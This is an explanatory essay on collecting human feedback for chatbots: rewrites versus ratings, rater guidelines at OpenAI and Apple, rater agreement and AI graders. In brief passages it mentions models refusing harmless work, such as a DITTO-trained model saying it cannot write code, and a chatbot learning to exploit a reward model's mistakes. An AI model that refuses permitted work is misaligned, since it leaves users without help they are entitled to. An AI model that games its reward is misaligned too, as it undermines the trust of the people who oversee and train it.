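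## When does a rewrite teach more than a rating?

Google told its staff in February 2023 that Bard learned best by example. *Llama 2* (July 2023) came close to the opposite conclusion about Meta's own chatbot, stating that supervised data (answers written by people) "may no longer be the gold standard". By then, Meta's researchers relied mostly on people's choices between answers the model had written.

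Both companies could have been right, because the value of a rewrite depends on how often the model already gives a good answer and on what else the rater could have done with the time.

### The case for each

A rewrite can show the model an answer it would almost never give. With the reward gap of 1 and the β of 0.5 from the *Casablanca* example, RLHF raises the plain style from one answer in 1,000 to only about seven in 1,000. Reaching half of all answers with the same β would require a gap of about 3.5, which means raters would have to prefer the plain style 97% of the time. Engineers could also reach half by cutting β to 0.14, but the weaker penalty would apply to everything else the chatbot learns, including ways to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

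Repeating the whole process also works, but slowly. If the company collects new comparisons on the changed model and measures the penalty from that model, each round multiplies the odds of the plain style by about 7.4. The style's share rises from 0.1% to 0.7%, then 5%, 29% and 75%, so it takes four rounds before the chatbot usually avoids claiming a feeling. A modest batch of rewrites could introduce the style at the start.

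Rating is quicker than rewriting, and the rater only has to recognise a good answer. Someone who couldn't write a decent sonnet can often tell which of two is better. Meta's researchers similarly point out that people can criticise art without being accomplished artists. They argue that a model that imitates written answers can do no better than the best of the people who wrote them. When raters compare the chatbot's answers instead, they can pick the better one even if none of them could have written it.

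Judging an answer isn't always much easier than writing one. To judge Bard's answer about which telescope first photographed a planet outside the solar system, a rater has to know or look up the correct telescope. Typing "the Very Large Telescope" then takes only a few seconds. Ratings save the most time on long answers that a rater can judge after one quick read, but a rater reading that quickly can miss a false sentence in the middle.

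A rewrite also carries more information than a rating. Many of Meta's researchers had at first preferred written answers for their "denser signal". When the reward model can't predict which of two answers a rater will prefer, the comparison has a training loss of 0.69, whichever the rater picks. The first three words of the *Casablanca* rewrite, "I can't watch", had a loss of 3.10. But much of the loss in a rewrite comes from the rater's phrasing rather than the correction, and the training program can't separate the two. A comparison carries far less information, but all of it is about which answer the rater judged better.

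### A hundred hours of raters' time

Suppose, for illustration, that a rewrite takes 15 minutes and a comparison takes three. A company that pays for 100 hours of work can get 400 rewrites or 2,000 comparisons.

All 400 rewrites can show the style the company wants. A comparison of two answers teaches that style only if exactly one of them has it; otherwise, the rater has to choose for some other reason. If the model uses the style with probability p and writes the two answers independently, the chance that exactly one has it is 2p(1 − p).

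| How often the model already uses the style | Useful comparisons out of 2,000 | Rewrites that show the style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 400 |
| 1% | 40 | 400 |
| 11% | 392 | 400 |
| 20% | 640 | 400 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 400 |

The numbers are about equal at 11%, but that isn't a true break-even point, because nobody knows how many comparisons one rewrite is worth, and some raters will choose the wrong answer even in a useful pair. The top row is still clear enough, since the company would pay for 100 hours and get four useful choices.

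Engineers can improve these odds by choosing the pairs, for example by instructing the model to avoid claims of feeling in one of the two answers. For Llama 2, Meta took the two answers from different versions of the model and varied how randomly it picked words, which made the answers more diverse.

A choice between two similar answers teaches a reward model very little. Meta's raters recorded how much better the chosen answer was, as well as which one they preferred. On a test of helpfulness, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices that raters had marked "significantly better". It predicted 54.7% when they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

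Comparisons also go out of date, because the reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the chatbot's answers change, so Meta collected new comparisons every week using its latest models. The 2,000 comparisons in the example would be one batch of several. A good rewrite, however, is still a good answer after the company replaces the model that wrote the original.

### From 13,000 written answers to 1.4 million comparisons

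OpenAI used both kinds of feedback for InstructGPT in 2022. Contractors wrote about 13,000 answers from scratch, which served the same purpose in training as rewrites would. They then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, producing between 200,000 and 1.2 million ranked pairs.

The ratings improved the model considerably. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters preferred the largest finished model in 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size trained only on the written answers. People who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of the contractors who trained it.

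However, this doesn't show that ratings are better than written answers, because the second stage started from a model already trained on the written answers and used additional prompts and labour. OpenAI didn't train a comparison model on the extra answers its contractors could have written in the time they spent ranking.

Meta used written answers and comparisons in a much more lopsided ratio. It began with public collections of example answers, but the model improved when Meta set aside millions of them and used a smaller number that its own contractors had written with more care. Meta stopped after 27,540 written answers, and by the end of the project it had collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than 50 times as many.

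A small check of 180 examples prompted the change. The researchers compared the contractors' answers with the fine-tuned model's and were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. At that point, a company that pays someone to write an answer often gets an example no better than the model could produce itself.

Another of their reasons was that even skilled contractors write very differently from one another, and a model that imitates all of them also learns from their worst answers. In their experience, a reward model quickly learned to give those answers low scores. They also thought people were more consistent when comparing two answers than when writing one, and they found reinforcement learning effective for its cost and time.

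This is mostly the researchers' explanation of why their project succeeded. They didn't test it by spending the same money on written answers. But their argument about writers has probably become stronger since 2023, because models have improved much more than people's writing has. A company that wants useful rewrites now has to find people who can write better than the model, at least on the relevant subject.

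Meta still used written answers when Llama 2 lacked an ability. To give the model a sense of time, the researchers collected 1,000 examples tied to particular dates, with questions whose answers depend on when someone asks, such as how long ago Barack Obama became president. After this training, the model handled dates consistently in dozens of informal tests.

### Rewrites and ratings in conversation

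A year earlier, Xu, Ung and colleagues, another group at Meta, had compared several kinds of feedback on the same chatbots in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022). They paid crowdworkers to ask a chatbot for help with everyday tasks, such as finding a healthy recipe or choosing gravel for a driveway. Workers marked each answer as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. If it was unsatisfactory, they wrote what was wrong and picked a cause: a bad search query, bad use of the search results, or something else.

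If the cause was something else, the worker wrote a better answer, and the conversation continued as though the chatbot had given it. The worker could then finish the task even with a poor chatbot, and give feedback on the later steps.

The researchers used the feedback to train two chatbots that could search the internet, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each with about 3 billion parameters. Crowdworkers then talked to the new versions and marked which answers were good:

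| Feedback used in training | Good answers, BlenderBot 2 | Good answers, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written criticism | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good or bad ratings | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Rewrites | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to individual steps, such as the search query | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to individual steps, plus ratings | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Rewrites helped the weaker chatbot more than ratings did, while the stronger one, SeeKeR, improved more with ratings, as expected from the table of useful comparisons. SeeKeR already gave a good answer about half the time, so ratings had plenty of good answers to reinforce. The pattern could be a coincidence, since there were only two chatbots and they also differed in design.

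The first round produced 38,523 rated answers and 6,601 rewrites, or nearly six ratings for every rewrite. This is close to the five to one in the 100-hour example only by coincidence, because the researchers didn't give each kind of feedback equal time. Workers rated every answer but rewrote only those with a particular kind of fault.

The results also depended on the training method. The ratings figures in the table come from DIRECTOR, a method in which the model estimates whether each possible next word belongs in a good answer and uses that estimate as it writes. When Xu and colleagues used the same ratings only to pick the best of several finished drafts, BlenderBot 2 reached 36.1% and SeeKeR 53.7%. For the written criticism, they trained the chatbot to reproduce the criticism, with a marker to show that it wasn't an ordinary reply. This is an indirect way to teach better answers, and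 Xu and colleagues didn't rule out that other methods would get more from the same comments.

Both chatbots did best with a combination. Correcting a search query takes only a few words and fixes the cause of the bad answer. Rewriting only the final answer leaves the chatbot to make the same bad search next time.

The feedback also helped a much larger model, BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters. It was trained on workers' corrections to the small chatbots, along with other conversations. It gave good answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a general model of the same size given only a few examples in its prompt. The other conversations account for some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that the work of Google's staff may have remained useful after Google replaced Bard's model in May 2023.

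### Correcting a sentence or marking its errors

Raters can also point to the faulty words without replacing them. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, measured how long this takes, using English-to-German machine translations of TED talks. Ten students, most training as translators or interpreters, each corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for 100 more.

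Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The difference was 42 seconds on average.

The researchers then trained one version of the translation model on about 1,000 marked sentences and another on about 1,000 corrected ones. For marked sentences, the training made the unmarked words more likely and the marked words less likely. Both versions raised the model's score from 23.9 to 24.6 on BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a person's reference translation. But marking improved the model more for the same amount of the students' time. When the researchers used only a fifth of the corrections, which had taken the students about as long as marking the full set, the score was 24.1, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

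All these gains are small, and BLEU penalises a correct translation that uses different words from the reference. Three bilingual raters also compared each trained model with the original. Leaving out identical translations, they preferred the correction-trained model 49% of the time and the mark-trained model 43% of the time, so corrections may have been slightly better per sentence. Kreutzer and colleagues estimated that marks become more efficient once annotators have worked about five and a half hours in total, which is very little for a company.

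The corrections did no better partly because the students changed too much. They left 26% of the sentences alone when marking, but only 0.3% when correcting. One student replaced a plain German phrase for "it was" with a longer one that means the same thing. The model then learns to avoid wording that was fine.

The students also missed errors in fluent sentences. The machine's output gave the name of cadnano, a program mentioned in the talk, as "Caboano". The students didn't fix it when they corrected the text, so the wrong name went into the training data.

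In another test, the researchers reduced each correction to a single number, the share of words the student had changed, and trained on that. The BLEU score was again 24.6, so by this measure the model had learned nothing from the students' new wording beyond how bad the original sentence was. The researchers suspected that scoring against reference translations hid some of the difference between the methods.

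Raters can't mark a word that isn't there. The students also complained that they couldn't show where words should move. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) dealt with word order by having professional translators mark a word as incorrect if it belonged elsewhere in the sentence. The translators could also skip a sentence if they didn't know the subject well enough, an option that would have suited many of Bard's testers.

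Marking later worked for chatbot answers too, in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, where the model revised the marked passages itself. If a medical answer lacked a warning, someone would still have to write it, or at least say what is missing.

### Four emails or 500 choices

An individual's writing style is a good test of rewrites, because a chatbot is unlikely to match it by chance. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that learns a style from fewer than ten examples.

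DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on a person's examples. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts. DITTO treats each example as better than any of the model's answers, and answers from later versions of the model as better than those from earlier versions. DPO uses these pairs to train the model, which then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. This turns a handful of examples into a large set of comparisons without anyone rating answers.

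The researchers tested DITTO with 16 people, each of whom supplied four emails. Participants could start from a draft by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and they often changed nearly half of it. They then compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO's emails won 69% of their comparisons. Those from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same four emails won 56%, and those from GPT-4 with instructions the participants had written won 47%. Many participants were doctoral students used to instructing chatbots, but they still conveyed their style better by writing emails than by describing what they wanted.

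To compare examples directly with ratings, one of the researchers wrote four examples and also made 500 choices between pairs of the model's answers. Training on the 500 choices gave much worse results than DITTO. The choices worked better when the pairs came from a model that had already learned from the four examples, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500. At one minute each, 500 choices take more than eight hours, and most people can write four emails in much less time.

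Shaikh and colleagues attribute the failure to the pairs, in which neither answer sounded like the person choosing. This is the case in the top row of the table, where hardly any pairs are useful. The experiment supports having the person write a few examples and letting the program create the comparisons. It doesn't show that imitation trains a model better than comparison does, because DITTO itself relies on comparisons. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one person, who had helped to develop the method, and a test on 20 pairs of answers.

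The method has a serious drawback for a public chatbot, because models trained this way tended to lose general abilities. Some refused to write programs, with answers like "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers avoided this by switching the training off for unrelated requests. Meta had a milder problem when it trained on comparisons. The third version of Llama 2 became worse at writing rhymes, but recovered after the researchers put the best answers from earlier versions back into the training data.

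### Written criticism

A rater can also explain what is wrong and leave the rewriting to someone else, or to a model. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected criticism of 81,642 answers, each comment two to ten sentences long, but used human edits of far fewer. They didn't send editors the answers that most critics had called perfectly helpful, because those needed no changes, or the ones most had called not helpful at all, because those needed complete rewriting rather than light editing.

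To test whether criticism helped, the researchers trained one model to edit answers with it and another to edit without it. On difficult prompts, the original answers scored 85.0. Editing with criticism raised the score to 86.4, while editing without it lowered the score slightly, to 84.5. On easier prompts, the model that edited without criticism did better, scoring 67.4 against 64.4 for the model that used it. The differences are small, and the margin of error on the difficult prompts was about 1.5 points either way. It makes sense that criticism would help more when the fault is hard to find.

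A company can also use human criticism and edits to train models that produce more of both. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also trained a model to write criticism, then ran it with their edit model on answers to about 22,000 prompts. When they trained the original chatbot on the results, its score on the difficult prompts rose from 85.0 to 88.4. A reward model had picked the best of several edited versions, so the gain can't be attributed to the edits alone. The researchers also didn't test what the same budget would have achieved if spent entirely on ratings.

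Edits that users make for their own purposes cost the company nothing extra, which changes the cost comparison between rewrites and ratings. The 2026 experiments by Misra and colleagues on such edits favoured a combination of methods, as those by Xu and colleagues had four years earlier, but the 2026 experiments used only simulated users. Neither this work nor NVIDIA's compares rewrites with ratings for an equal number of hours, so the best evidence for that comparison is still the translation study, which had ten students.

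### Rewriting Bard's answers to beat ChatGPT

Contractors for Scale AI, a company that supplies human feedback, combined rewriting with comparison when they worked on Bard. They generated thousands of answers with ChatGPT, compared them with Bard's, and worked to improve Bard's, according to Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework*, which summarises a Business Insider report based on Scale documents. Managers acknowledged that ChatGPT's answers were often better, with clearer formatting and more interesting facts. Contractors could earn a 15% bonus for answers that beat ChatGPT's.

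This arrangement addresses one of Meta's objections to written answers, because comparison with a strong competitor can expose weak rewrites before the model learns from them. It also gives the writer a definite target. But a contractor who has just read ChatGPT's answer may unintentionally borrow its structure or facts, and a company that judges rewrites against ChatGPT is likely to get rewrites that resemble it.

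Borrowing would also be a legal problem, because OpenAI's terms prohibit using its output to train competing models. Windows Central says the contractors used ChatGPT "to train and improve Bard". Scale denied this, saying that it had never used ChatGPT's answers to train Gemini or any other model, and that the documents showed standard side-by-side evaluations, which people often mistake for training.

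The denial and the documents are compatible if ChatGPT's answers were used only for comparison and Bard learned from the contractors' rewrites. The published accounts don't show how much of ChatGPT's wording ended up in those rewrites.

### Choosing between them

A rewrite is worth the extra work when the model rarely gives the answer the company wants and the rater can write it. The model may need to learn a new rule, such as never claiming a memory, or an unfamiliar style. Rewrites also help with a fact that the model gets wrong almost every time, because raters can't supply the right answer by choosing between two wrong ones. If the rater has to research the fact anyway, writing the correction takes little more time than rating.

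Once the model regularly gives good answers, rating them is usually a better use of time than rewriting them. Rating is also the only practical option when the model writes better than the rater, provided the rater can still recognise quality. A company can start with rewrites and move to comparisons as the model improves, as OpenAI and Meta did. It may have to return to rewrites whenever it adds a rule the model doesn't yet follow.

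For a long answer with one fault, marking the fault or leaving a short comment is quicker than rewriting and, unlike a thumbs down, shows where the problem is. If something is missing, the rater needs to comment or add the text. A light edit suits an answer that is mostly sound, but the rater still has to check all of it. None of these methods helps if the rater doesn't know the subject, though letting the rater skip the question avoids harm.

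By these standards, Google's 2023 request to its staff was reasonable for factual errors. Bard's model was small, its mistakes were frequent, and Google employed people who knew many subjects. The request made less sense for tone. If Bard already sounded polite and casual in many of its answers, employees could have taught it that tone faster by choosing between two of its drafts.

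## How are rater instructions written?

Rater instructions explain what makes one answer better than another, and their length varies. Google gave staff who compared Bard's drafts a page of dos and don'ts, while Apple gave people who scored a digital assistant's answers about 170 pages. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes in detail version 3.3 of Apple's document, dated January 27, 2025, which an anonymous source leaked. Apple had not answered the outlet's request for comment by publication. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) reports that version 3.1, from September 2024, had been on the public web for some time. That version seems to differ little from the leaked one.

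### Six scores and a comparison

Apple's raters work in three steps. They first judge the user's request, which may be unclear, inappropriate or harmful. Then they score each answer on its own, and finally they compare two answers. The scores cover six categories, in this order:

| Category | What the rater judges | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Whether the answer does what the user asked, including what the user only implied | Fully, partially or not following |
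| Language | Whether the language, spelling and units suit the user's country | The rater flags problems |
| Concision | Whether the length is right and nothing distracts from the answer | Good, acceptable or bad |
| Truthfulness | Whether the facts are right and match any text the user supplied | Truthful, partially truthful or not truthful |
| Harmfulness | Whether the answer could hurt the user or others | Not, maybe or clearly harmful |
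| Satisfaction | How good the answer is overall | Highly or slightly satisfying, slightly or highly unsatisfying |

Separate scores give engineers information that a plain comparison lacks. If an assistant's answers score well on concision but badly on truthfulness, engineers know to work on truthfulness. The categories also serve as a checklist, since a rater who has to score truthfulness is more likely to think about whether the answer is true.

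Some categories don't have their everyday meaning. If a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, a correct fact from outside the article makes the summary "not truthful". Harmfulness covers hate speech, encouragement of suicide and false medical claims, but Search Engine Land's list of harms also includes anything related to Apple's brand, people and products, which puts Apple's commercial interests in the same category as its users' safety.

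The satisfaction score combines the other five with qualities such as formatting and creativity. Apple's rating tool shows an error if a rater tries to mark an answer "highly satisfying" when it is even slightly harmful, not fully truthful, badly written, too wordy or contrary to the user's instructions.

In the last step, the rater marks one of the two answers as "much better", "better" or "slightly better", or marks them as the same. To decide, the rater weighs the same six qualities again and must put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Search Engine Land describes no formula for adding up the six scores.

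### What each score means

Writers of instructions describe each point on the scale so that strict and generous raters give more similar ratings. In Apple's scheme, an answer is "partially truthful" if its main claim is right but a supporting detail is wrong or the reasoning is flawed. An answer can be "fully following" even if it misses a requested word count by up to 5%, such as 209 words when the user asked for 200. A 500-word answer for the same request is "not following". Raters have to use their judgement for lengths in between.

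OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or expressed an opinion. At first OpenAI asked them whether an answer was "potentially harmful". It dropped that question because they had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text. Instead it asked, for example, whether the answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Raters can settle most of these questions by reading the answer, but they can't use them to report a harm that OpenAI didn't think of.

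Long instructions are also prone to mistakes. For a separate test of toxic language, OpenAI asked contractors to score how plausibly a model had continued a sentence. The introduction to the instructions gives a scale of 0 to 2, but the definitions below it run from 1, "not at all plausible", to 7. A later paragraph says a plausible continuation would score 2. Presumably someone lengthened the scale in the definitions and didn't update the other two passages.

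### Which quality wins

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI told contractors producing training data for InstructGPT to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, its instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled InstructGPT's training data, but to put truth and safety first when they tested the model. Its researchers explained that putting truth and safety first in training would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request. The right level of caution depends on the application, and a model that learned to refuse might also turn down harmless requests. InstructGPT still invented facts less often than GPT-3, the model it was built from, so the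 more helpful answer must often have been the more truthful one too.

The evaluation rule had an exception. The more truthful and harmless answer should normally win, but raters were to prefer the more helpful answer if it met three conditions:

- It was much more helpful than the other answer.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The subject was not a high-stakes one, such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications.

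Apple's rule, as Search Engine Land reports it, has no such exception. Truthful and safe answers should always outrank misleading or harmful ones, however eloquent. The same article says that an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better. The two statements are compatible if the emotionally aware answer is also true, but a rater who remembered only the second could easily reward an answer that is comforting but false.

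### A friendly answer with a wrong date

Suppose a parent writes that her daughter is giving a talk about Mars tomorrow and asks how many moons the planet has. One answer is "Two, and they have wonderful names: Phobos and Deimos, Greek for fear and dread. Asaph Hall discovered them both in 1887. Good luck to your daughter!" The other is "Two." The friendly answer gives the wrong date, since Hall discovered the moons in 1877.

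The rule OpenAI used for its training data put helpfulness before truthfulness. Raters following it would prefer the friendly answer, because the daughter can use the names in her talk.

Apple's rule gives the opposite result. The friendly answer is only partially truthful, so the tool won't let the rater call it highly satisfying. The curt answer is true, but the rater may mark it down for leaving out the names. Both could then be rated "slightly satisfying", and the rater would choose "Two." in the comparison because truthfulness takes priority there.

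OpenAI's evaluation rule leaves more to the rater's judgment. A talk about Mars is not high-stakes, so the rater should prefer the friendly answer if they consider it much more helpful and its wrong date a slight error. If the parent had asked how many tablets her daughter could take, and the friendly answer gave the wrong number, the rater should prefer the curt answer.

The company trains on whichever choice the rater makes. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving each kind of answer half the time, and the reward model learns to score the winner 1 point higher. With β at 0.5, as in the *Casablanca* example, the friendly kind would rise to 88% of answers under the first rule and fall to 12% under Apple's, even though the question, the answers and the rater are the same.

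Apple's rule may also inadvertently make the chatbot curt, because the winning answer is shorter and colder than the losing one as well as more accurate. This will probably happen if most of the false answers in the data are friendly and most of the true ones are curt. It would be better to compare two friendly answers that differ only in the date. A rater produces such a pair by correcting 1887 to 1877 and leaving the rest alone, although plain DPO handles such similar pairs badly.

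### Examples and hard cases

Terms such as "accurate" give raters little guidance on their own, so instructions also contain examples. OpenAI's instructions included the question of why Hillary Clinton went to jail. She never did, so a good answer rejects the premise, and it would be misleading to answer that the reasons are unclear.

The most useful examples come in pairs, with one case where a rule applies and one where it doesn't. OpenAI told raters that an answer shouldn't assume facts the user hadn't supplied. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the chatbot shouldn't invent the excuse that the user is busy this week. But if the user wants an email to Socrates, it can invent any details the email needs. Apple's language rules include a similar pair. An assistant should write "football" rather than "soccer" for a British user, but it shouldn't give a Canadian user a reading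 list of only Canadian authors unless the user asks for one.

No set of examples covers everything. OpenAI let contractors skip very unclear tasks and ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Contractors could also declare a tie, for instance when two answers were harmful in different ways and it wasn't clear which was worse. OpenAI discarded ties before it trained the reward model, so both skips and ties kept guesses out of the training data. But if raters skip most of the hard questions, the model learns little about them.

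Apple's raters can mark an answer "maybe harmful" or call two answers the same, but Search Engine Land doesn't describe any way for them to pass a difficult case to someone else. If they are still unsure, Apple suggests that they ask themselves which answer they would rather receive as the user. OpenAI gave its contractors nearly the same advice for borderline cases. This advice is easy to follow, but it encourages raters to use their own taste, which the definitions were supposed to limit.

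### How much do raters agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters make the same choice. By this measure, agreement was 72.6% among InstructGPT's training contractors, slightly below the 77.3% among a second group who hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test. Researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the contractors weren't unusually careless. All 19 contractors who answered a survey said the instructions had made clear what they were supposed to do.

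Raters would agree some of the time even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters choose between answers shown in random order, with no ties, chance agreement is 50%, and 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.45. The correction for chance is much larger for labels that raters seldom use. If two raters each tick "no" for violent content on 95% of answers, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 93% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.26.

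When raters use a scale, a weighted kappa weights each disagreement by how far apart the ratings are. The quadratic version squares that distance. On a five-point scale, two raters who strongly prefer opposite answers are four steps apart, so their disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-step difference.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported this measure of agreement for two collections of ratings. It was 0.268 for MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA collection of about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Raters chose opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues restored the HelpSteer2 examples with the most disagreement, which NVIDIA's public version excludes, so agreement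 calculated from the public version would be higher.

### Vague rules and real differences

A company can reduce some disagreement by writing a better rule, but some of it reflects what people want. Zhang and colleagues read through samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes, often more than one for the same pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
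| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

These percentages are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about what caused the disputes (kappa just under 0.6). Still, errors explain a minority of the disputes, so raters who disagree with the majority usually haven't made a mistake.

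Clearer rules help raters most when a request can be read in several ways. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database system). In one answer the chatbot introduced itself as a database server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The instructions could state which reading to prefer, or tell raters to reward an answer that asks the user which one they meant.

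Another user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejected the idea, and the other listed some methods. Two raters who read this request the same way and have memorized the rules can still rate the answers differently because they disagree about hitting animals.

A company can test which kind of disagreement it has by tightening a rule and having raters judge the same pairs again. If raters who can explain the rule correctly still disagree, the cause is probably a difference in values or taste. This check isn't perfect, because a strict enough rule will make raters agree about almost anything. If Apple told raters always to prefer the shorter answer, they would agree about length, but some users would still prefer long answers.

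In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the legal term "discretion" for the latitude that rules leave to raters. Like raters, judges have to apply general principles that conflict or don't quite fit the case. But judges build up precedents, and the legal system can review and correct their decisions, whereas a rater's click on an answer doesn't show which principle the rater applied.

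Buyl and colleagues inferred raters' priorities from their choices in two public collections of safety ratings. For each pair of answers, they determined which answer each principle favoured. Where principles conflicted, the choice showed which principle the rater had put first. Raters also often chose one answer when the principles agreed on the other. The researchers regard these choices as arbitrary, though some raters may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list of principles.

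An order of priorities can develop even if nobody writes one down. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) gives the example of raters who repeatedly favour "be helpful" over a competing principle, so that helpfulness has a higher priority in practice, whatever the official list implies.

Ordinary reward models handle real disagreement between raters badly. Companies usually train them on the majority's choice, which discards how many raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained one this way to predict helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the winner, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one answer and some the other. Training on every rater's judgement didn't solve the problem. They found that a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at identifying the pairs that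 divide people.

### Finding out what the ratings reward

Even when raters agree, they may be rewarding something the instructions don't mention. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to identify what raters reward without guessing it in advance.

Their program converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to any one pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which that feature is strong. A second language model checks the description on 300 other pairs. The researchers then calculate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

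Researchers applied the method to seven collections of ratings. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, though many of the refused requests were for toxic material. In HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, raters preferred direct advice to a clarifying question by 7 points. Apple and OpenAI both tell raters to reward a clarifying question when a request is unclear, so both companies would want to know whether their own ratings show the same pattern.

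A feature that predicts raters' choices may not be the reason for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters were 34 points less likely to choose answers that stressed sustainability. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to penalise the subject, even in answers to people who ask about it.

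Raters can also choose only between the answers they see. Community Alignment and another collection, PRISM, gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style and in whether the models answered at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with "diverse values", and these differed more in content.

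A company can correct the ratings once it knows what kinds of answers raters favour. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the LMArena votes, and it scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed up to 1,000 of the votes that most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, the score rose to 46.2% with no measurable loss on other abilities.

The features are only correlated with winning, so bold type may win votes or may just be common in answers that win for other reasons. The researchers also left out questions with a single correct answer, because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning are unlikely to show whether it is correct. The method might reveal that raters like the friendly tone of the Mars answer, but not that they overlooked the date.

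Two related projects also describe raters' preferences in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives a short list of written principles from ratings. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences, including the dislike of refusals, which *Inverse Constitutional AI* missed. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures traits its users choose beforehand. In all three collections it compared, raters tended to favour wordier answers. A company with a concision rule like Apple's could use such a tool to check whether raters follow it.

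These methods analyse ratings after people have finished. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) instead let people correct a model's inferences about them while they are still choosing. A language model first lists reasons for choosing each of two options, and the program condenses these into 10 or 15 qualities. After each choice, the person sees the model's conclusions about three of them, such as that they love emotional films, and can remove or change each conclusion.

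About 900 people tried this, half with moral dilemmas and half with films, and each made 20 choices. A model restricted to the named qualities predicted their other choices 8.1 percentage points better for dilemmas and 6.8 points better for films than a model restricted to the same number of random qualities. Letting people remove wrong conclusions improved predictions by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but didn't improve them for films. People in the film group still preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections.

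A rater who chose "Two." in the Mars example could use this to tell the model that she had nothing against warmth. However, the researchers didn't test chatbot answers with people. They ran only the first stage, in which 15 qualities, such as conciseness and emotional resonance, accounted for 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for films.

### Giving the rules to a machine

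Human raters are slow and expensive, so companies also have language models grade answers. These models follow written rules, much as human raters do. A general list of principles for a grader is often called a constitution, and a list of points to check in a particular answer is a rubric.

A rubric expresses the priority rule in points. For the Mars question, it might give one point for the number of moons and one for their names, and deduct one for a false statement. The friendly answer and "Two." would then score one point each. With a two-point deduction, "Two." would score higher, and with a half-point deduction, the friendly answer would. The person who sets the points decides how to weigh a false statement against missing information, so the grader only has to check the facts.

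A constitution leaves the priority of its principles more open. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that, when it trained its Claude models, the grader picked one principle from the list for each judgement instead of weighing them all. If a list had one principle about accuracy and two about warmth, and the grader picked at random, a friendly answer would beat an accurate one about two thirds of the time. The number of principles on each subject would then decide its priority, perhaps without anyone intending it.

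Buyl and colleagues also compared the priorities of three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with those of human raters, and found large differences. Reward models trained on people's choices could match human priorities closely, but chatbots trained with those reward models did not reliably do so. All three language models now have successors, so the gap may be smaller. Even so, a company that gives an AI grader the same instructions as its raters can't assume the grader will resolve conflicts the same way.

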